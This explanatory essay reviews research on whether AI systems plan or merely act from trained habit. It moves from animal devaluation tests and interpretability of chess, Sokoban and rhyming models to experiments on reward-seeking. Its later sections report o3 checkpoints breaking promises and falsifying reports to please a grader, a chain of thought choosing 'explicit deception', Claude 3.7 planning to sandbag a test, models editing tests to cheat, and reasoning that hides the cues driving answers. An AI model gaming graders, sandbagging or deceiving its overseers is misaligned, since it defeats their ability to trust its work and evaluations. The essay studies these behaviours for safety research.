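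Much of this result follows from the assumptions. If one way of reasoning helps everywhere and the alternatives help only locally, variety will naturally favour the general one. The equations add a list of quantities that researchers could measure, such as the skill gap and how well each skill carries over. The essay describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and proposes testing them on small language models in which an experimenter can adjust the starting tendency to think about reward.

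One questionable assumption is that getting better at a task directly does not improve the skill of reward-seeking. A system that has worked out that the grader rewards the right answer to a sum still has to do the sum. A reader of the essay suggested that if reward-seeking depends on skill at the task itself, there may be no reason for training to develop both. The same reader noted that arithmetic also carries over well between environments, so a skill can be general without being reward-seeking.

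In another exchange under the essay, a reader argued that reward-seeking and planning are separate. The essay's author had contrasted taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process in order to do well by it, and the reader thought this conflated the two. For example, an AI system might get reward according to a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Without any foresight, it might happen to interfere slightly with the sensor, get more reward and interfere more often, until it does so reliably. A different system might never consider its reward process, yet carefully plan to force the user to exercise for ever. Tampering with a reward therefore does not show that a system has a plan, and a system that never thinks about reward may still have one.

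Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another simple model to show how a system's condition before reinforcement learning affects the result, including "rich-get-richer" effects in which already common behaviour becomes more common. Different starting points might help explain why the experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured a rise in reward-seeking during one training run, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3.

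### Traits that spread during training

A trait can become more common without providing any advantage itself. If selection favoured green-stemmed weeds and they all happened to have thick roots, thick roots would spread too. Biologists describe such changes with an equation published in 1970 by George Price, who also helped develop the hawk–dove game. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for AI training.

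They start by giving every answer a score *s* for some trait, for instance 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level *T* is the average score over all the answers the system might give. Let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a particular answer. The change in the trait level is then

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* × Δ*s*].

The first term, selection, is the covariance between *ω* and *s*. It is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely on the whole. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for flattery, since a flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the system wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents the same thing.

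Suppose 20% of a system's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each by 1.2. Probabilities must sum to 1, so those of the other answers are multiplied by 0.95. The covariance between this multiplier and whether an answer is flattering is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%. The increase is the same whether the training step rewarded flattery or something else that flattering answers tended to have in common.

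Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, not directly on the trait. The trait spread when it was correlated with high quality and declined when it was correlated with low quality. A trait that no answer had at the start could not spread, just as a type with zero share cannot grow in the replicator equation.

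The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. To measure the suggestions' influence, they tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

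Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, because the reward did not explicitly target agreement with the user. The label fits thick roots better, because following the suggestion itself helped the model earn reward during training, rather than merely accompanying another trait that did. With four options, a model that cannot do the sum is right 25% of the time if it guesses and 50% of the time if it follows a suggestion that is right half the time. Following suggestions worked in a narrow set of tasks but failed in the test, where the suggestions were always wrong.

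The Price estimates closely matched the measured change in how often the models followed wrong suggestions. Because the equation is true by definition, this match shows only that the researchers could estimate its terms accurately from samples, which is useful for monitoring. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the equation as a form of accounting and not an independent law of change. To calculate *ω*, the researchers need the model's probabilities from after the training step as well as before it, so they cannot use the equation to forecast which traits will spread, and it does not explain why they do.

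*Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published in December 2026, aims to explain why training makes a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures involved. Arguments about these pressures, like those about simplicity and speed, have mostly been verbal, and measurements would give people who disagree something to test. The researchers verified the framework on models trained with different reinforcement learning set-ups.

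Such measurements could also test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours reward-seeking. In the example with 109 environments, each new environment added more training, so the general strategy benefited from a larger total. Variety might favour that strategy even if the total were fixed. Suppose developers can run 100,000 attempts. Dividing them equally among 1,000 environments instead of ten reduces the attempts available to each local skill from 10,000 to 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still improve through all 100,000.

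Searching ahead and reading instructions carefully may also work across environments, so varied training could strengthen planning, or the behaviour developers want, as well as reward-seeking. But if one of the ten tests is faulty, a system that follows its instructions to write correct code passes nine, while the reward-seeker passes all ten.

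## Tests that tell a plan from a habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it, or only because pressing brought food in the past. It will press in either case as long as it is hungry and the food keeps coming. Psychologists use a procedure called *outcome devaluation* to tell the two apart. They make the food unattractive to the rat away from the lever, then check whether it presses less before it has received any of that food at the lever again.

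### Spoiling the reward

The rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever removed, it eats the same pellets and is made ill by an injection, until it refuses to eat them. Finally the lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces anything. If it still produced pellets, the rat would get something disgusting whenever it pressed, and even a habit would soon weaken.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Their rats got two kinds of pellet, one by pressing a lever and the other for free. Some rats then fell ill after eating the kind they had earned, and the rest after eating the free kind. When tested later, the rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed the lever less than the others. All the rats had been ill and had learned to avoid one kind of pellet, so a general loss of health or appetite could not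 explain the difference.

No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so experience at the lever could not have weakened the habit more in one group than in the other. The rats must have learned that pressing produced a certain kind of pellet, and combined this with how much they now liked that pellet. This one-step world model is enough for a simple plan.

Adams reported the following year that long training changes the result. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they had developed an aversion to the food, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. The same movement can therefore start as a plan and turn into a habit. However, in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this change in people.

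A rat that presses less gives clearer evidence than one that keeps pressing, because a rat that keeps pressing may have formed a habit or may have failed to connect the pellets that made it ill with the pellets it earned by pressing.

### Stored and calculated values

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in the same way. A *model-free* learner, such as the Q-learning programs that set prices, stores a value for each action. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and what those results are worth, and uses both to calculate an action's value when it has to choose.

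Suppose that pressing a lever yields a pellet 80% of the time, that a pellet is worth 5, and that pressing costs 1 in effort. After enough training, both learners value pressing at

0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3

and doing nothing at 0, so both press. Now the value of a pellet drops to −5. The model-based learner calculates 0.8 × (−5) − 1 = −5 and stops at once. The model-free learner still has a 3 in its table, so it presses. During the test each press costs 1 and brings nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value falls to 2.6, then to 2.24, and drops below zero only after 14 presses.

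The name of a training method is not enough to tell how the trained system works. A model-free algorithm is not given a model of its surroundings and does not explicitly build one, but a network trained by it might still learn to predict the consequences of its actions, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

### The raven dispute

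In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens plan flexibly for the future. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the procedure. The ravens first learned to get food by putting a stone into an apparatus and by handing a bottle cap to a person. They also spent five minutes with other objects that never earned them a reward.

Each raven then chose between the useful object and three useless ones, when it could not yet use any of them. The chance to use the useful one came 15 minutes later or, in one version, 17 hours later. In another version, the raven could also choose a small piece of food and eat it immediately. Random choices would have been right 25% of the time, or 20% with the food included. The ravens did far better, and their choices were nearly perfect in the last two parts of the experiment.

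Earlier studies of planning in birds mostly used jays and other species that specialise in hiding food, so critics could attribute the results to an inherited skill. That objection applies much less to experiments with stones and bottle caps, which are not food. It is still unclear whether the ravens predicted how they would use the objects or had simply come to value them.

Lind simulated the experiment with a learning rule from Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. The rule stores two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of an action in a given situation, and the other, *w*, is the value of the situation itself. After an action leads to a new situation, both numbers move towards the value of that new situation:

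change in *v* = *α* × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*),

change in *w* = *α* × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*).

Here *α* is the learning rate, *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation (high for food, for example) and *w*′ is its learned value. Animal trainers use the same effect when they sound a click before every treat. The click becomes rewarding, and the animal will then learn to do things that produce only a click.

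In Lind's simulation, *α* was 0.2, the food was worth 6 and every action started with a value of 1. The rule's effect on a bottle cap is easiest to follow without Lind's small action costs and with every *w* starting at zero. The first time the raven hands over a cap and gets food, the situation "person present" gains a value of 1.2. The next time it picks up a cap and then meets the person, that 1.2 counts as a reward for picking up the cap. The value of picking it up rises from 0.8 to 0.88, then to 1.14, and reaches 5.98 after 35 trials, as many as the real ravens had in training with caps.

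The rule chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^*v*, where *v* is the option's value. If picking up a cap has a value of 5.98, the snack 2 and each of three useless objects 0.33, the simulated raven takes the cap 97% of the time. It turns down a snack it could eat now without predicting anything about the afternoon.

Lind ran the full simulation with 500 animals, and did the same for a 2006 experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both experiments, including the ravens' better performance. Lind suggests that the ravens did better because they had more training beforehand and had already learned which objects were useless. The 17-hour delay made little difference to the simulated birds because their learned values did not fade overnight.

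A simpler rule, in which situations cannot acquire value, failed because picking up a cap never produces food directly. The value of picking it up did not grow, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the snack. The results count against the simplest theory of learning by reward, but not against learning by reward in general.

Kabadayi and Osvath showed that ravens choose objects they can use only later, even when they could eat something now. They did not show how the ravens do it, because the birds had already earned food with the same objects and kept earning it throughout the tests. Lind showed in a simulation that a familiar kind of learning is enough to produce roughly these results, but not that the ravens learned this way. The simulation underestimated how well the ravens did with stones, and Lind had to guess how much they had learned about the useless objects. Lind concludes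 only that nobody can rule out this explanation.

Part of the dispute is about the word "planning". In a reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot perceive, in areas where it has no inherited predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet this definition, but they cannot imagine an outcome, so they do not plan in the stricter sense of comparing predicted results.

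A well-trained habit can look just like a good plan. Enquist and colleagues show that their rule comes close to optimal behaviour in many environments, given enough experience, so better performance would not distinguish the two. A devaluation test would be more informative. Suppose a raven learned to earn cheese with a stone and meat with a bottle cap. The experimenter could then make meat unattractive while both objects were out of sight, and afterwards let the raven choose between the stone and the cap. Under Lind's equations, the value of picking up a cap changes only after the raven has picked one up again, so on the first trial a simulated raven would choose as before. A raven that predicted what each object would earn should prefer the stone immediately. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they cannot learn the right answer during the test.

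### Looking inside a chess network

Researchers can't read a raven's expectations directly, but they can record and change every number inside an artificial neural network. The numbers a network calculates between its input and its output are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small, separate program trained to read some fact from them, such as which move the network will make later.

A successful probe does not by itself show that there is a plan, because behaviour can be predictable without being planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many later numbers from its activations, although the task requires no planning. The network may also contain the information without using it. The stronger test is to change the supposed plan and see whether behaviour changes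 to match, just as Adams and Dickinson tested rats by changing the value of the food.

Chess became an important case because networks can play it very well without searching through possible moves as ordinary chess programs do. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes such play as arguably approaching grandmaster level. This skill might come from a huge collection of rules of thumb or from some form of look-ahead inside the network.

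Jenner and colleagues examined a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual search, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A probe identified White's *second* move in such puzzles with 92% accuracy from the network's activations for the starting position. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the answers by itself.

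The researchers then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. Replacing the activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) made the network less likely to choose the correct *first* move, with an average effect equivalent to lowering that move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

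They also found a route the information takes. One component of the network uses a grid of 4,096 numbers that control how much information passes between each pair of squares. In over a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing only the number that links the second move's square to the first move's had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

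This is good evidence that a later move influences the present one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, which a plan requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider alternative lines, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance depends heavily on the position.

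Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer of the same network but not in the final output. Probes and patching showed the look-ahead working much as it does in puzzles the network solves. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move.

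The researchers suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safety from ordinary positions where caution helps. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before, so caution was sometimes right. The network contained the information it needed to do better, as did the rats that kept pressing for food they would not eat. A researcher who finds look-ahead inside a system therefore cannot assume that the look-ahead determines what the system does.

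### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC networks play Sokoban very well after model-free training. They repeat their internal calculations several times before each move and solve more puzzles if they get extra time at the start.

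Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that some of the network's activations predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. Training also encouraged a tendency to walk in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave the network more time to calculate before it pushed any boxes.

Bush and colleagues require a planning system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read from the network, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows, these directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five steps. In some examples, the network replaced a route that led to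 a dead end with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the routes guided behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short solution, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They then changed the network's activations to represent the short route as one it would never use, and the first step of the long route as one it would take. A trial counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the longer route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

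| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also produced the longer solution about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, so just disturbing the network sometimes has this effect. But the targeted changes produced it more often in every comparison, by 25 to 77 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans, though the evidence that it evaluates them relies more on selected examples.

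Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores its routes in grids of numbers that match the board. A high number for a square in a "push right" grid means that a box there will go right. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The parts of the network that extend the routes encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model.

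When the researchers erased what 59 of these grids had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other grids reduced it by 10.5%. They also tried to make the network move the player differently, which worked 53.2% of the time when they changed the grids directly and 20.7% of the time when they changed the activations picked out by a probe. The probe had relied partly on activations that were merely correlated with the plan.

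The researchers conclude that the network is a learned optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with a goal that differs slightly from its reward. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in the game, but the grids do not represent the length of a route. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer one. The network is more than a table of habits, but its "goal" is only to get the boxes onto the targets in the current puzzle.

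### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one *token* (a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break) at a time. A model could rhyme by improvising most of the line and selecting a rhyming word only near the end, or by selecting the word first and writing a line that leads up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. To make its calculations easier to read, they approximated parts of it with 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

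The researchers suppressed those features and strengthened one for "green". The last word changed only if they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, they strengthened "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line also changed. A poem about moonlight, for example, ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If the model had only stored the word and produced it later, the words leading up to it would not have changed. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the others, or the researchers' method may have missed the features.

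Hanna and Ameisen turn the distinction into two requirements. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would probably write "is" without that representation, so this is forward planning at most.

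Researchers tested open models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Of the five models they examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was reliable. Switching off the internal features that represented the coming word made it worse at choosing "an", and strengthening such features in models that had failed improved their choices. This is backward planning, though only one word ahead.

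Rhyming couplets gave much less evidence of planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line switched it to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. Near the end of the second line, the model took information about the sound from the end of the first, much as a person might write most of a line before looking for a rhyme.

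*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a simple way to change a model's rhyme. Researchers average the activations for lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and use the difference to push the model from one rhyme to the other. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used this method and activation patching on three larger models. In Gemma-3-27B, the information that controlled the rhyme moved to the line break partway through the network, as one would expect from the work on Claude. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed at the last word of the first line, and changes at the line break had no effect. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Llama is the largest of the three.

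Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same planning site in four much smaller models. Changing features just before the rhyme had the largest effect, and in two of seven set-ups it raised the probability of a chosen word from almost zero to 48% and 85%. But a change made there directly affects the next word, so it would work even on a model that never planned. When Jacopin strengthened a word at the line break instead, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

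Jacopin says this limits how far the finding about Claude extends but doesn't refute it. The models were much smaller than Claude, and the method for choosing features favoured those that produce a word immediately over those that might prepare for it. Even if a test clearly found no plan at the line break, the model might keep its plan elsewhere. The models in all these experiments are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their failures to plan are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

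The type of training may also affect whether a model plans. During ordinary training on text, a model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, even if it would have written different ones. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning may increase it because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

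### A plan for one line is not a lasting goal

When Claude 3.5 Haiku plans to end a line with "rabbit", the plan explains why the line mentions hunger. The plan doesn't show that the model will try to bring up rabbits in the next poem, or that it would return to them if a reader changed the subject. The Sokoban network's plans can cover 50 steps, but each new board has new targets.

A lasting goal would have to keep guiding behaviour when the task changes. One sign of such a goal might be an internal state that stays active across unrelated tasks and leads the system to the same outcome by different means, just as Bennett's animal digs, climbs or turns over stones to get food. If changing that state altered behaviour in all those tasks, including some the system had not met in training, the results would be hard to explain as a collection of short plans. To count as an intention in Bratman's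 sense, the goal would also have to resist reconsideration, so researchers would need to test whether the system kept to it when another option looked slightly better.

None of the chess, Sokoban or rhyme experiments attempted this. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming, which suggests that the Qwen models learned planning one kind of task at a time. Hanna and Ameisen also note that a hidden goal might not lead to any single telltale word like "rabbit". They propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or advice, and tracing which internal states caused it.

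## Whether language models that act strategically have plans

Weeds, robots and pricing programs can all behave strategically without planning. A sceptic might argue from them to language models as follows:

1. Training strengthens behaviour according to its results.
2. A process that selects behaviour by its results can produce strategic behaviour in systems that have no goals or plans.
3. Strategic behaviour in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model has a plan.

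The first two steps are correct, at least for reinforcement learning, but the third doesn't follow from them. They show that strategic behaviour doesn't prove there is a plan, but it may still make one more likely. A wet street is evidence of rain, even though street-cleaning lorries also leave streets wet.

### How much one act can show

An act supports one explanation over another if the first explanation makes the act more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

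odds of a plan afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the act given a plan ÷ chance of the act given a habit).

Suppose a plan and a habit seem equally likely to explain a model's behaviour, and the model then acts strategically in a situation that is new to it. If the act is 80% likely given a plan and 10% likely given a habit, the odds in favour of a plan rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. In a familiar situation, the act may be equally likely under both explanations, in which case it isn't evidence for one over the other.

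| What happens | Chance given a plan | Chance given a habit | Probability of a plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts in a familiar situation | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| The model acts in a new situation | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| The model fails to act in a new situation | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Someone who began by giving a plan only a 10% chance would end up at 47% after the act in the new situation.

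The sceptic can still dispute the 10%. An experimenter knows what a rat has learned in the box, but it is hard to say which situations are new to a language model. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that people devise schemes to deceive others and gain power, that descriptions of their methods will be in the training text, and that models can copy and generalise them. A new scenario may closely resemble many thrillers. If a habit of continuing such stories makes the act 40% likely even without a plan, observing the act only doubles the odds of a plan, raising its probability from 50% to 67%.

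Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. Ten results with odds of 8:1 would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent, but if an overlooked habit explains the first result, it probably explains the other nine. A better experiment makes a change that would affect planned behaviour but not habitual behaviour, as outcome devaluation does with rats.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

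*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model chooses its actions by what it believes its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. A model that does this, a reward-seeker, behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

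They didn't do this by putting a statement in the prompt. According to OpenAI's account of the method, models can be suspicious of claims in the prompt, which makes such experiments unreliable. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward this.

Instead, the researchers *fine-tuned* the models, which means they trained them further on a small body of text, in this case invented news articles, memos and academic papers set in a world where the desired claim was true. Each version of that world had about 4,600 documents. The documents described what the grader or some other party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so a model could not copy the behaviour from them.

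A single new belief would have been hard to interpret. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So each copy of a model learned two opposed preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotes and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, they preferred the reverse. The measure is

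logit(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the leadership prefers them),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used odds because a plain difference between percentages has little room to grow when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership, and tested whether the method could identify which was which. It usually could. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and training weakened that preference without quite reversing it.

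The researchers mainly studied OpenAI's o3, using four *checkpoints*, copies saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, the users, the leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws. Each combination had two opposed conditions, which made 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whichever party it was paired with. Preferences among the other three parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more obedient to any authority they had read about.

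The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than the harmless use of quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping that promise and completing the work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the opposite.

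| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave the same pattern.

A model with a fixed habit of finishing coding tasks would have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended on something it had learned from documents that didn't mention this task. In that respect, the checkpoint resembles the rat that stops pressing a lever for food because the food made it ill in another place.

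The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it was trained on any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished work therefore changed little, and the fall to 9% came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent, whichever behaviour the grader rewarded.

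The result fits a very simple plan, in which the model represents what the grader rewards and picks the action that will earn that reward. But the model could also be applying a rule that training has strengthened, "do whatever the grader is said to reward", without comparing the results of different actions. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both. Their definition also covers a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification. Their experiment does not separate these cases.

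It does distinguish a general tendency from a narrow trick. Redwood Research had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. Højmark and colleagues gave them the same documents about coding style. For one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests would not lead a model to write its loops the way a grader prefers.

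### A null result on Olmo 3

The o3 evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models often failed to recall those beliefs in more complicated tasks. A reader of the online post *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expected safety training to give the leadership's wishes more weight than they had in these results, and thought a strong company policy on quotation marks was so odd that it would influence the models less.

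Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that if the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, researchers could not tell whether the model had none or the set-up was poor.

Such a result came in December 2026 from vigji, who was taking a course called ARENA. The experiment was repeated on Olmo 3, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3's developers have documented its training unusually well and published copies of the model from before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the reward depends on an automatic check of the answer.

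Any of several differences between the studies might be responsible. Olmo 3 comes from a different developer than o3 and had a different mix of training stages and tasks. vigji compared it before and after RLVR, whereas the o3 checkpoints all came from within a single run. The fine-tuning also differed, since vigji released *adapters*, small sets of added weights, while Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of each o3 checkpoint. The use of adapters is unlikely to be the full explanation, because they were enough to detect reward-seeking in gpt-oss-120b. Perhaps reward-seeking spreads only after longer or more varied training than Olmo 3 received, as the simple models of competing strategies predict, but nobody has tested this.

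RLVR did make Olmo write more often that it was probably being evaluated. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* reports that the rate was about 1% during training on ordinary text. It rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, collapsed when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and rose again with RLVR. It roughly doubled between two releases that differed only in about three further weeks of RLVR. This finding is compatible with vigji's, because a model can write that it is being tested without this affecting what it does. Together, the two findings suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model about graders without making it act to satisfy them.

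### Plans that models write out

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that users may not see, before they answer. In one example from the promise task, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that the leadership wanted honesty and considered admitting that it could not do the work. It predicted that if it did, the unit tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. It decided to make the promise and break it, and described this as "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues say they picked this transcript because it was striking. If the text describes what produced the act, the model had a plan, since it compared the predicted results of two actions with a goal and chose between them.

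A language model generates each word from all the words before it, so a conclusion it has written down can affect what it does next. But models often act in ways that don't match what they have written.

Sometimes a model writes a plan that it doesn't carry out. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7 had information that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It wrote that it would give some wrong answers on purpose, but then wrote that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted correct answers.

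In other cases a model acts on something it never mentions. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added hints about the right answer to multiple-choice questions. The models frequently switched to the suggested answer, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. The o3 data show a similar gap. In tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without writing about a grader.

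A plan that a model doesn't write down may still leave traces inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite two reports by Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The second finding is better evidence than any transcript because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. Changing the Sokoban network's stored routes was better evidence than reading them for the same reason.

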